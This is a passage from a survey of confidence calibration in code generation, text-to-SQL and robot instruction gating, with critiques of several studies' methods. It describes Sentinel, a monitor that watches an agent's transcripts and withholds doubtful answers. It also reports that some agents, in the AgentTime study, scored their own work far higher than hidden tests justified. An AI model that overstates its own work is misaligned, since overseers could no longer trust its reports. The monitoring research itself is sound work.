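Training can also improve calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares several kinds of reinforcement learning on four sets of programming problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the average ECE was 0.315. Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence together, with the formula in the previous section, lowered it to 0.228, and a new method called CREDO lowered it to 0.138. Accuracy was about 50% in all three cases, so the better calibration didn't make the code less accurate. CREDO's advantage over the combined reward came from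 the three harder sets. On HumanEval+, where the models got about 85% right, the combined reward gave slightly better calibration. CREDO may have mainly learned how hard each kind of problem is.

### Newer and larger models

Results from models with 7 billion parameters may not apply to the much larger ones that most people now use for programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate their chance of solving each BigCodeBench task before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

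The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the whole task before estimating its chance of success. This makes the estimate a fairer test of prediction, but the setup is less representative of how people use these models. The test also measures a model's confidence that it can solve a task, rather than its confidence that a particular program is correct.

In a second experiment, the models decided whether to accept coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so $L$ was 1 and the threshold was 0.5. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. Unlike the small models in Moon's trivia tests, these models made choices that broadly followed from their own estimates. But their estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs.

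Given the results of a few jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the jobs it was offered. Its AUROC did not improve, but it earned more because it accepted fewer jobs that lost money. Its stated confidence fell only a little, which suggests that it became more cautious about acting on its estimates without correcting them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed when given similar results.

Outside programming, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model of each generation was consistently better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating a confidence of 0.5 every time. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103.

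*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which agents rebuilt existing programs and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. These scores estimate how much of a program works. A program that passes 95% of its tests is still wrong, so it would be dangerous for a system to read an accurate score of 95 as a 95% chance that the program is correct.

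In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished code from real projects was correct. Half of the 2,180 pieces of code were wrong, and the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. The Claude models and some others accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41–58% of the correct code. On the AUROC scale used here, the best reviewer scored no more than about 0.58.

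This test was unusually hard because each wrong piece of code had a correct counterpart, written by the same model for the same request, so recognising a difficult task did not help a reviewer tell them apart. The models also gave only a verdict, and a numerical score might have carried more information. Still, the test closely resembles the choice a system faces when it must decide whether to run a particular program, and these models' much greater ability to write code did not make them good at that choice.

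### Working code that is not secure

A program can pass every functional test and still be open to attack. A login function that pastes the user's name directly into an SQL query works for ordinary names, but someone could type a piece of SQL instead and read the whole database.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* measured confidence that code was secure separately from confidence that it worked, for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular weakness. The researchers ran functional tests and then simulated an attack. Only 31–44% of the programs that passed the functional tests also withstood the attack, though the rate would presumably be higher on ordinary tasks.

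The models' stated confidence in security was much too high, with an ECE of about 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini. The method exaggerates this overconfidence because the researchers asked how likely the code was to be secure *assuming* it passed the functional tests, but counted a program as secure only if it also passed those tests. About 39% of GPT-4o-mini's working programs were secure, but only 14% of all its programs were both working and secure. A calibrated answer of 0.39 to the question asked would therefore have looked 25 points too high.

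The study also gives results for working programs alone, where the question and the criterion match. These results give a fairer estimate of how badly the models judged security, with an ECE of 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.15 for Gemini. The models were even worse at judging whether their code worked, with an ECE of up to 0.78. The researchers suggest this is because a dangerous function call is visible in the code, whereas a missing library or unexpected setting shows up only when the program runs. Some of these failures may also be trivial. In a later repair experiment, GPT-4o-mini's code failed mainly because it printed "Greetings!" without a line break at the end.

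The study's ECE of zero for agreement among samples, which would mean perfect calibration, is circular. The agreement score was the share of a task's 20 programs that passed the security tests, so it was calculated from the same results it was meant to predict. A system in use would not have those results.

High confidence was a poor guide to secure code. About 34% of all the programs GPT-4o-mini wrote had a stated confidence of at least 0.8 and were insecure by the study's definition. That figure is a share of all programs, though the study presents it as the failure rate among confident ones. The failure rate among confident programs is much higher, and would be about 71% even if every secure program also scored at least 0.8.

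Low confidence was not much use for automatic repair either. When the researchers sent programs with low recalibrated scores back to the models to fix, at most 2.4% became secure. GPT-4o-mini's repairs broke 69% of the programs that had worked. A system that finds a doubtful program would do better to show it to a person than to ask the same model to fix it.

Calibration was even worse when the models had to fix known vulnerabilities in real projects with many files, where ECE was 0.70 or higher for all three. Part of the increase came from patches that broke the build, which counted as insecure, but ECE was still about 0.5 among patches that did build. GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of at least 0.8 to nearly every insecure patch it wrote, so an execution threshold of 0.8 would have stopped almost none of them.

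## Confidence and silent errors in database queries

A wrong database query can run without an error and return a plausible result, like the earlier flight query that filtered on the destination instead of the origin.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe a typical case. Someone asks how many of an organisation's sites in one state hold a certain chemical. With invented names, the model's query would look roughly like this:

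```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sites WHERE location = 'Ohio' AND chemical = 'acetone'
```

The query returns 2, but the true answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago and now records the state at the start of each site's identifier. The people who maintain the data know this, but the column names don't show it.

That is a wrong answer to a question the database can answer. For other questions, no correct query exists. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, give the example of a request for the average attendance capacity of all the shows in a database about orchestras. The database records attendance but not capacity. The model wrote

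```
SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show
```

and the database returned 1326.4. The only right response was to say that the database doesn't hold this information. A confidence score should be low for both queries, but for different reasons. Comparing the question with the list of columns could reveal that capacity is missing before the model writes any SQL. The same comparison would find nothing wrong with the location column.

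A query can also be right on one reading of the question and wrong on another. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) asked four models for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. All four models averaged the daily prices, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the other figure as well.

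In 204 tests of this kind, the models returned both readings in only 15–58% of the cases where they could compute both. They could usually compute the omitted reading when asked for it alone. A confidence of 0.95 may therefore be accurate as the probability that the SQL fits a reasonable reading, but much too high as the probability that it returns the number the analyst wanted.

### What counts as a correct query

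Researchers usually judge a query by comparing it with a reference query. As the first section explained, requiring identical SQL is too strict, and requiring only the same result on one database is too lenient. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured this leniency in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, using Spider, a widely used set of questions about many different databases. They found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries return the same result on the database supplied with the benchmark. Only three pairs still matched across a suite of test databases with the same structure but different contents. They also made small damaging edits to reference queries, such as dropping a condition, and 7% of the damaged queries still passed as correct when checked on the single database.

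Using many databases doesn't help if the reference query is wrong. One Spider question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and returns an empty table, so a model that finds the number is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate from an audit by two SQL experts that about 17.5% of the 508 questions they used have a defective reference query.

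The reference also reflects only one reading of the question. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions with two valid readings in BIRD, whose queries are more complex than Spider's. Accepting either reading raised the four models' accuracy on these questions from 25% to 57%. A model could look badly overconfident on these questions just because the annotators chose the other reading.

Some researchers now ask a language model to grade the answers instead. Venkat and Anjali did so because BIRD's own rule marked only 54.2% of GPT-5.1's answers correct, partly by rejecting answers such as 0.83 where the reference had 83%. The choice of grader can change the results considerably.

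### The 2023 comparison with dialogue

In 2023, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained the same small T5 and BART models on dialogue requests, including the SMCalFlow calendar programs, and on database questions from Spider and a conversational version of it. The models were fairly well calibrated on dialogue, but all of them were substantially overconfident on SQL.

Spider's smaller training set accounts for less than a fifth of the difference in ECE between Spider and SMCalFlow. Spider had 7,794 training examples and SMCalFlow had 108,753, so the researchers retrained the smallest T5 model on only 7,794 SMCalFlow examples. Its ECE on SMCalFlow rose from 1.27 to 2.40, on a scale of 100, compared with 7.64 on Spider. These figures are for the model's confidence in single tokens when the earlier tokens are correct, so they aren't comparable with the errors for whole programs given elsewhere.

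Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme then measured how familiar each test question was, using the probability assigned to it by a small language model trained on the training questions. As questions became less familiar, accuracy and confidence both fell on calendar requests, but on Spider accuracy fell slightly while confidence rose. For the largest T5 model, ECE was also about twice as high on the most difficult Spider queries as on the easy ones.

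Part of the apparent overconfidence came from counting only identical SQL as correct. A mid-sized T5 model looked much less overconfident when the researchers instead compared query results on a suite of test databases, but it was still overconfident at every confidence level.

Spider also differs from the calendar task in that it tests a model on databases it never saw in training, whereas every calendar request uses the same set of functions. A model that has learned which columns usually answer a question about flights may apply the same pattern, with the same confidence, to a database organised differently.

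### Confidence when the data change

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested the effect of such changes more directly. They used five systems built on T5, Llama 3 and GPT-4. Three tests used new databases, new query structures or longer queries than those in the training data. A fourth used EHRSQL, a set of hospital questions in which the database stays the same but some test questions are unanswerable. For most systems, they scored each query by the model's uncertainty at its least certain token, and a simple classifier used that score to reject likely errors.

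For the larger T5 model, the classifier caught 92% of the errors on the hospital questions, and only 9% of the queries it rejected were correct. On new databases it caught 82% of the errors, but 44% of the queries it rejected were correct. Somov and Tutubalina conclude that under such changes only one or two requests in five would still get a correct answer. They get this figure by subtracting the share of rejected queries that were correct from the model's overall accuracy, although the two are shares of different totals. By their own definitions, the larger T5 model would still correctly answer about half of the requests about new databases, and about 9% of the answers it delivered would be wrong, down from 29%.

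Averaged over the four tests, recalibration with isotonic regression lowered the larger T5 model's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.11, but lowered one Llama 3 model's score only from 0.22 to 0.20. The recalibrated scores matched accuracy well on the hospital questions but poorly in the three tests with new databases or queries. This fits the idea that unfamiliar databases caused much of the overconfidence in 2023, but doesn't prove it.

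Somov and Tutubalina also found that the classifier was better at catching queries for unanswerable questions than wrong queries for answerable ones. A benchmark with many unanswerable questions can therefore make a confidence score look better at catching mistakes like the site count than it is. The classifier was also no more likely to reject long wrong queries than short ones.

### Scores that use the structure of SQL

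A score based on the probabilities of all tokens gives a column name and an optional keyword equal weight. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) presents a score that ignores tokens that can't affect the result, such as extra spaces and the optional word `AS`. It adds together the probabilities of equivalent choices, such as `!=` and `<>`, or the same two conditions in either order. It then averages or multiplies the remaining probabilities, which are mostly for table names, column names, joins and conditions.

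The table compares this score with others for GPT-4o-mini.

| Score | AUROC on Spider | ECE on Spider | AUROC on BIRD | ECE on BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Agreement among query results | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| All tokens, average | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| All tokens, product | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| SQL-aware, average | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
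| SQL-aware, product | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

Stated confidence is nearly useless here, and on BIRD it is off by an average of 52 percentage points. The SQL-aware score is the best on both benchmarks, but only when the token probabilities are combined the right way. Multiplying them works better for Spider's short queries and averaging them for BIRD's longer ones, so a company would have to test both on its own questions. Removing the step that ignores uninformative tokens lowered AUROC more than removing any other step.

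The SQL-aware score requires the model's token probabilities. Checking whether results agree works without them, but Dave and colleagues point out that the system then has to run several queries for every question, which takes time on a large database.

Venkat and Anjali tested agreement in a commercial product that answers questions about company data, using the newer GPT-5.1. The product's original score was the lower of an agreement score, based on five samples, and a checklist score, based on checks such as whether the tables exist and whether each number in the written answer appears in the results. On BIRD, its AUROC was only 0.624, and the system withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. Agreement provided nearly all the useful information, but the formula discarded most of it because a single unsupported remark in the commentary could reduce the checklist score to zero.

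They then wrote a simpler rule and finalized it before testing it on Spider. Under this rule, the system shows an answer without a warning if at least four of the five samples return the same result and no check fails. AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.725, and the share of correct answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%. Of the answers shown without a warning, 95.7% were correct, compared with 92.6% of all answers. Agreement alone had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.749, so the remaining checks did not appear to improve the ranking.

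Agreement between samples can't detect the mistake in the site count, because all five samples would probably use the same out-of-date column. Averaging agreement with a direct estimate from a model acting as judge raised AUROC to 0.837. But the judge was GPT-5.1 itself, and a related model had graded the answers. The gain was smaller when answers were graded by the benchmark's own rule.

### A guarantee that depends on its labels

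A method called *conformal risk control* can turn almost any confidence score into a guarantee about errors. A tester takes $n$ questions with checked answers and looks for the lowest confidence threshold at which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $k$ is the number of wrong answers the system would have delivered at that threshold and $\alpha$ is the chosen limit. With 254 questions and a limit of 10%, the system may deliver at most 24 wrong answers. If new questions come from the same source as the checked ones, the chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 10%.

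The guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor, though a poor score makes the system abstain more often. The guarantee limits the average error over all questions, including those the system doesn't answer, with every abstention counted as harmless. A system that answers half its questions could therefore stay within a 10% limit even if one in five of its answers were wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover a switch to a different database, and unlike an execution threshold, it doesn't limit the risk of any particular query.

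The measured risk also depends on how answers are judged to be wrong. Liu and colleagues had open models specialised in SQL write 50 queries for each question, and used agreement among the results as the confidence score. They followed the usual practice of using verdicts from a single database to set the threshold for a 10% limit, then measured the risk again with other judges. The table shows the share of all questions that got a wrong answer.

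| Judge of the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The single database used to set the threshold | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| A suite of many test databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The risk stayed within the intended 10% when measured by the verdicts used to set the threshold, but the experts judged the systems' answers wrong about twice as often.

The suite of test databases was not a reliable substitute for the experts. It underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for the other. The experts rejected 15–18% of the answers that the suite accepted, and agreed with only about 37% of its rejections. Using the suite both to group the queries and to set the threshold still reduced the risk that the experts measured by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, mainly because the system answered different questions.

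The experts judged only one run from each of two models, and the researchers used the suite's verdict for questions the experts left undecided. Other ways of resolving those questions still gave a risk about 6 to 12 points higher than the single database indicated.

Liu and colleagues found a related problem with scores based on agreement. On all four models, all four agreement scores had a higher AUROC when the same databases were used both to group the queries and to judge the answers. Results for agreement on a single database, including those for GPT-4o-mini, may therefore be somewhat too favourable.

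### A penalty for wrong answers

Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for abstaining. Lee and colleagues therefore built their benchmark around a score with a penalty $c$, which plays the same role as $L$ in the execution threshold:

| Question | The system answers | The system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | +1 if correct, −c if wrong | 0 |
| Unanswerable | −c | +1 |

The final score is the average over all questions. Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that refuses every question scores 50% whatever the penalty. The unanswerable questions ask for missing columns, for knowledge from outside the database, or for tasks SQL can't do, such as finding which features influence attendance.

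In one test, GPT-4o screened out questions about flights that looked unanswerable, and GPT-3.5 wrote queries for the rest. Together they scored 88.9% with no penalty and −2.5% with a penalty of 10 per mistake, a difference that implies 87 mistakes in 952 questions. When GPT-4o also checked the finished queries, the mistakes fell to three, and the score at a penalty of 10 rose to 51.4%.

That is barely better than refusing everything. According to the published scores, the system answered about 376 of the 476 answerable questions correctly without the final check, and only about 43 with it. The check removed 84 mistakes but also more than 300 correct answers. At a penalty of 10, it still improves the score, since the 84 mistakes would have subtracted 840 points.

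Across all methods and databases, only two of 56 results scored better than refusing every question when the penalty was 10 per mistake. One of the two came from a system that delivered a single query. The strictest version of the score sets the penalty equal to the number of questions, so one mistake outweighs correct answers to all the others.

### Sentinel, a monitor for hospital queries

Song and colleagues used the same kind of score to test Sentinel, the monitoring system they built around their hospital agent. The agent writes down its reasoning, runs a query and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it commits to an answer or gives up. Sentinel reads the transcript without changing the agent. The transcript contains the agent's own explanations, but also things the agent doesn't control, such as error messages and empty results.

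Two small text classifiers score the transcript. One estimates the probability that the database can answer the question, and the other estimates the probability that the agent's answer will be correct. To train them to make predictions from unfinished runs, the researchers cut past transcripts off after each step and labelled each partial transcript with the run's eventual outcome.

Sentinel can stop the agent at three points:

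- **Before the first step.** If the question looks unanswerable, the agent never starts. The researchers set the threshold so that this check would wrongly stop at most 0.5% of answerable questions in the calibration data. The same check also runs after each step.
- **During the run.** In an optional mode, Sentinel stops the agent when a correct answer has become too unlikely, which saves computation.
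- **At delivery.** Sentinel withholds the answer unless its estimated probability of being correct reaches the execution threshold. This estimate combines the classifier's score with ten other measurements, such as the number of failed queries, and isotonic regression calibrates it.

The questions came from EHRSQL and concerned MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive-care records. Song and colleagues used 6,179 questions for training, 2,160 for calibration and 2,101 for testing. No question template appeared in more than one set. Only 60 of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that refused every question would score about 0.03.

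| Agent | Delivered answers correct without Sentinel | AUROC of the correctness classifier | Score at penalty 1, without and with Sentinel | Score at penalty 9, without and with Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.76 | 0.08 → 0.24 | −3.02 → 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.79 | −0.02 → 0.21 | −3.53 → 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 0.71 | −0.23 → 0.06 | −3.91 → 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | 0.92 | −0.46 → 0.10 | −5.72 → 0.03 |
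| Phi-4-mini | 9% | 0.92 | −0.46 → 0.04 | −4.64 → 0.03 |

At a penalty of 1, Sentinel raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's delivered answers from 54% to 69%, while coverage fell from 84% to 55%. The optional mode also cut the agent's steps by 13% without lowering the score.

At a penalty of 9, only three of GPT-4o's answers had an estimated probability above 0.9, so Sentinel withheld almost all of them. This raised the score from −3.02 to 0.03, but a system that refused every question would have scored about the same without running an agent. The result is useful because Sentinel's probabilities were accurate enough to show that the agent wasn't ready for a penalty this high. On the test questions, the ECE of the final estimate was between 0.03 and 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the uncorrected score.

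GPT-4o-mini did a little better at a penalty of 4, where Sentinel delivered answers to 17% of the questions and 86% of those answers were correct. A hospital might find that worthwhile for routine counts, if staff could look up the other answers themselves.

The size of the gains depends on the definition of a correct answer. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether two results were equivalent, so that 90 would match 90.0. Under the benchmark's stricter rule, only 52% of the answers that Sentinel delivered for GPT-4o at a penalty of 1 were correct, and its advantage over refusing everything fell from 0.21 to 0.03. The true advantage is probably between those two figures. Two of the researchers checked 100 difficult verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, the judge disagreed with them about a quarter of the time, but it was too lenient about as often as it was too strict.

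Sentinel is also likely to be worse at recognising unanswerable questions in practice. Its classifier for these questions had an AUROC of 0.98 for GPT-4o, but a simple model that used only the words in the question reached 0.955. The unanswerable questions in the training data came from about 16 short templates that look different from the other questions, whereas real users would phrase such questions like any others.

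### Better agents and quieter failures

Song and colleagues warn that Sentinel may work less well as agents improve. The correctness classifier worked best on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Phi-4-mini, the two least accurate agents, because their failures left obvious traces such as repeated errors. GPT-4o's failures looked more like its successes. But the classifier worked worst on Llama-3.1-8B, which was also often wrong, so accuracy isn't the only factor. Five agents are also too few to establish a trend.

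The agents are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the three open models are small by current standards. Song and colleagues train the classifiers separately for each agent, so the results don't automatically carry over to a newer agent.

Evidence from newer models partly supports the warning. In the product that Venkat and Anjali tested with GPT-5.1, checking for visible errors such as missing tables added little beyond measuring agreement among samples. The current models that Xu and colleagues tested chose one reading of an ambiguous request, and no failed query or error message revealed the choice. Better agents also make fewer mistakes for a classifier to learn from. An agent with 92.6% accuracy gets fewer than 80 of the 1,034 Spider questions wrong.

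Higher accuracy also makes a monitor less necessary. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, an agent that is right 92.6% of the time gains 0.26 per question by delivering every answer, whereas GPT-4o in the hospital test had to withhold almost all of its answers. But Spider is an old public benchmark with fairly simple queries, and a company's own database may have many columns whose names no longer match their contents.

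For such columns, Venkat and Anjali propose checks based on definitions approved by the people who maintain the data. Recording that the state is now part of the site identifier would be enough for a system to catch the wrong count of 2, even if all five samples agreed on it.

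## Choosing between executing, asking and refusing

The hospital monitor in the previous section could only deliver an answer or withhold it. An assistant can also ask the user a question, if the user is available. When a user who knows two people called Dana wants meetings with Dana cancelled, a short question settles which meetings to cancel. A refusal leaves the work undone, and a guess may cancel the wrong ones. But a question takes the user's time and the reply may be wrong, so the assistant needs a rule for when to ask.

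### The price of a question

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives such a rule for robots that take instructions in plain language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks an object or ability it needs) or unsafe. A *loss matrix* sets out how bad each response would be in each case:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
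| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers reflect priorities rather than accident records. The robot estimates the probability of each condition and chooses the response with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise unsafe. The expected losses are

$$\text{execute: } 20(1-p) \qquad \text{ask: } p + 2(1-p) \qquad \text{refuse: } 4p.$$

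Executing is better than asking when

$$20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad 18(1-p) < p, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{18}{19} \approx 0.947.$$

Refusing is better than asking when $4p < p + 2(1-p)$, which means $p$ below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.947 the robot should ask.

A robot that couldn't ask would compare only $20(1-p)$ with $4p$ and execute when $p$ is above 5/6, or 0.833, the two-way threshold for $L = 5$. Being able to ask raises the threshold for executing, because asking about a doubtful instruction has a lower expected loss than refusing it. At $p = 0.9$, executing has an expected loss of 2.0 and refusing 3.6, so a robot limited to those two should execute. Asking has an expected loss of 1.1, so a robot that can ask should do that instead.

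The boundaries move when the whole "ask" row becomes cheaper or more expensive:

| Cost of asking | Refuse below | Execute above |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.22 | 0.974 |
| As in the matrix | 0.40 | 0.947 |
| Double | 0.67 | 0.889 |
| Triple | 0.83 | 0.833 |

If the penalty for asking triples, the two boundaries meet and the robot never asks. The same probabilities might therefore lead to different behaviour for a user who is driving and a user at a desk.

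Raising the loss from executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 moves the execution boundary to 98/99 and leaves the refusal boundary at 0.4, so the robot asks about every instruction it no longer executes. This result depends on keeping the loss from asking about an unsafe instruction at 2, as Derner does when testing other matrices. In his analysis, the 2 consists of 1 for the question and 1 for the risk that the person insists and the robot gives in, which corresponds to one such failure in 20. If the loss from a failure is 100, the same risk contributes 5, and the loss from asking rises to 6. The robot should then refuse below 0.67 instead of 0.4.

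With all four conditions in play, the robot should execute only if

$$p_{\text{clear}} > 5\,p_{\text{ambiguous}} + 2\,p_{\text{infeasible}} + 18\,p_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

A single confidence score of 0.90 is not enough to choose between executing and asking. Suppose two instructions are each clear with probability 0.90 and ambiguous with probability 0.05. If the remaining probability is 0.03 infeasible and 0.02 unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.67 and the robot should execute. If the split is instead 0.01 and 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.99 and the robot should ask.

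### CATWAY on household and factory instructions

Derner's system is a *gate*, software that decides whether an instruction goes ahead. It asks a language model ten times which of the four conditions applies, then asks it once to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turns the answers and scores into a probability for each condition. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions and left it unchanged for every test.

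The tests used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. They covered 441 further household instructions, 181 for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 that other researchers wrote for a smart home. The table gives the mean loss per instruction, averaged over the six configurations.

| Method | Model answers per decision | Household | Factory and delivery | Smart home |
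|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Threshold on the ten votes | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Prompt that states the loss matrix | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Agent that simply writes a plan | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Prompt for "execute", "ask" or "refuse" | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Prompting the model for a decision was only slightly better than having the robot ask about every household instruction, which would give a mean loss of about 1.02.

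Unlike the last three methods, the simple threshold had labelled examples to learn from, and CATWAY's advantage over it was not statistically significant outside the household setting. The prompt that stated the losses also did better than the earlier experiments with stated penalties would suggest. Outside the household setting, it was significantly worse than CATWAY for only two of the six configurations, both without reasoning. CATWAY's ten extra answers per decision therefore clearly improved results in the household setting, where it was fitted, but the improvement elsewhere is less certain.

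CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions under any configuration, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1% for each configuration. The other methods were nearly as safe. Over 852 decisions each across the six configurations, the plain prompt executed one unsafe instruction and the prompt with the loss matrix executed four. Most of the difference in loss must therefore come from less serious mistakes, such as acting on an ambiguous instruction. CATWAY was also more cautious with clear household instructions, executing 72% of them, against 92% for the plain prompt.

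These decisions were about text, and no robot acted on them. Derner wrote the factory and delivery instructions with help from Claude Opus 5.5, which is related to one of the tested models. He also saw test results before settling on the 120 designs to compare and the rule for choosing among them, although the choice itself used only the calibration data.

### When all ten votes agree

CATWAY needs the extra scores because votes alone can leave a gate unable to execute anything. If all ten answers are "clear", the raw share is 1.0, which is too confident. A common correction adds a small number $\nu$ to the count for each condition, so that the conditions nobody voted for keep some probability:

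$$p_{\text{clear}} = \frac{10+\nu}{10+4\nu}, \qquad p_{\text{each other}} = \frac{\nu}{10+4\nu}.$$

Putting these into the rule for execution gives $10 + \nu > 25\nu$, so the gate executes after a unanimous vote only if $\nu$ is below 5/12, or about 0.417. Above that value, it asks about every instruction unanimously voted clear. It doesn't execute instructions with split votes either, because they are even more doubtful.

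For Gemma without reasoning, the calibration data gave a $\nu$ of 0.447. Its ten votes had been unanimous on 98% of those instructions, so nearly all of the gate's decisions depended on whether $\nu$ was low enough to execute unanimous cases. It was not, and the vote-only gate executed no clear instructions in any test. The same happened with Claude Haiku without reasoning. If Gemma's $\nu$ had been 0.398, the next value on the grid that Derner searched, its gate would have executed all the unanimous cases. When he refitted $\nu$ on random resamples of the calibration data, Gemma's value was too high to execute them about half the time.

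The caution was defensible in the household tests, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the factory and delivery tests, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, and the gate's 42 questions were needless. The gate's mean loss in those tests was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for prompting Gemma for a decision.

The scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk help because they can differ between two instructions that both get ten votes out of ten. Using these scores, CATWAY executed at least 89% of the unanimous "clear" cases in the new settings. Taking more samples doesn't necessarily add this kind of information. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicted what a person in a kitchen video would do next. The confidence in its top prediction was better calibrated with a single run than with five runs combined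 in any of three ways.

### KnowNo and its guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an older approach that doesn't use a loss matrix. KnowNo makes a robot ask when more than one action remains plausible. If the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the language model first lists up to four possible actions. KnowNo adds one more, "an option not listed here", and gets the probability the model assigns to each.

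The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, which is related to the method that limited wrong database answers in the previous section. For a target of 85%, the researchers take 400 scenarios with known answers and set the cut-off so that the right option would be kept in at least 341 of them. In practice they set it a little lower, to allow for an unlucky sample. For new scenarios of the same kind, the remaining options then include the right one at least 85% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is. Poor calibration only leaves more options, so the robot asks more often.

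In one experiment, a robot arm using PaLM 2 sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which the model hadn't been given. With a target success rate of 75%, the arm completed 74% of its tasks, up from 38% without help, but it requested help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of runs. PaLM 2 is now old, and a current model might need less help.

A target success rate treats all failures alike. Unless somebody sets separate targets, it allows the same risk of putting the metal bowl in the microwave as of fetching the wrong drink. KnowNo also has no separate penalty for refusal, though the person can stop the robot. The approach does avoid the problem with the unanimous vote, because the robot goes straight to execution when the set has one member. A version that Derner built on the ten votes did worse than CATWAY in the household tests, with a mean loss of 0.399, but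 about equally well in the factory and delivery tests (0.053) and the smart home tests (0.105).

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the right option. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help on 67% of the tasks. If the person had answered one question in ten wrongly, the success rate could have fallen by nearly seven points, below the target.

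### Confirming a paraphrase

DidYouMean, a 2023 system by Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, asks users to confirm doubtful calendar programs before they are run. Most users can't read the programs, so a second model translates each one back into English. The user compares this paraphrase with the original request and accepts or rejects it. In tests, users sometimes answered wrongly.

They took 100 programs that their parser had scored below 0.6, spread evenly over that range, and showed a paraphrase of each program to three paid judges. All three agreed on 79 of the 100, and the majority decided the rest. The last two columns of the table below give the total gain or loss at two values of $L$, without subtracting anything for the questions asked.

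| System | Programs run | Right | Wrong | Total at L = 1 | Total at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 | −34 | −168 |
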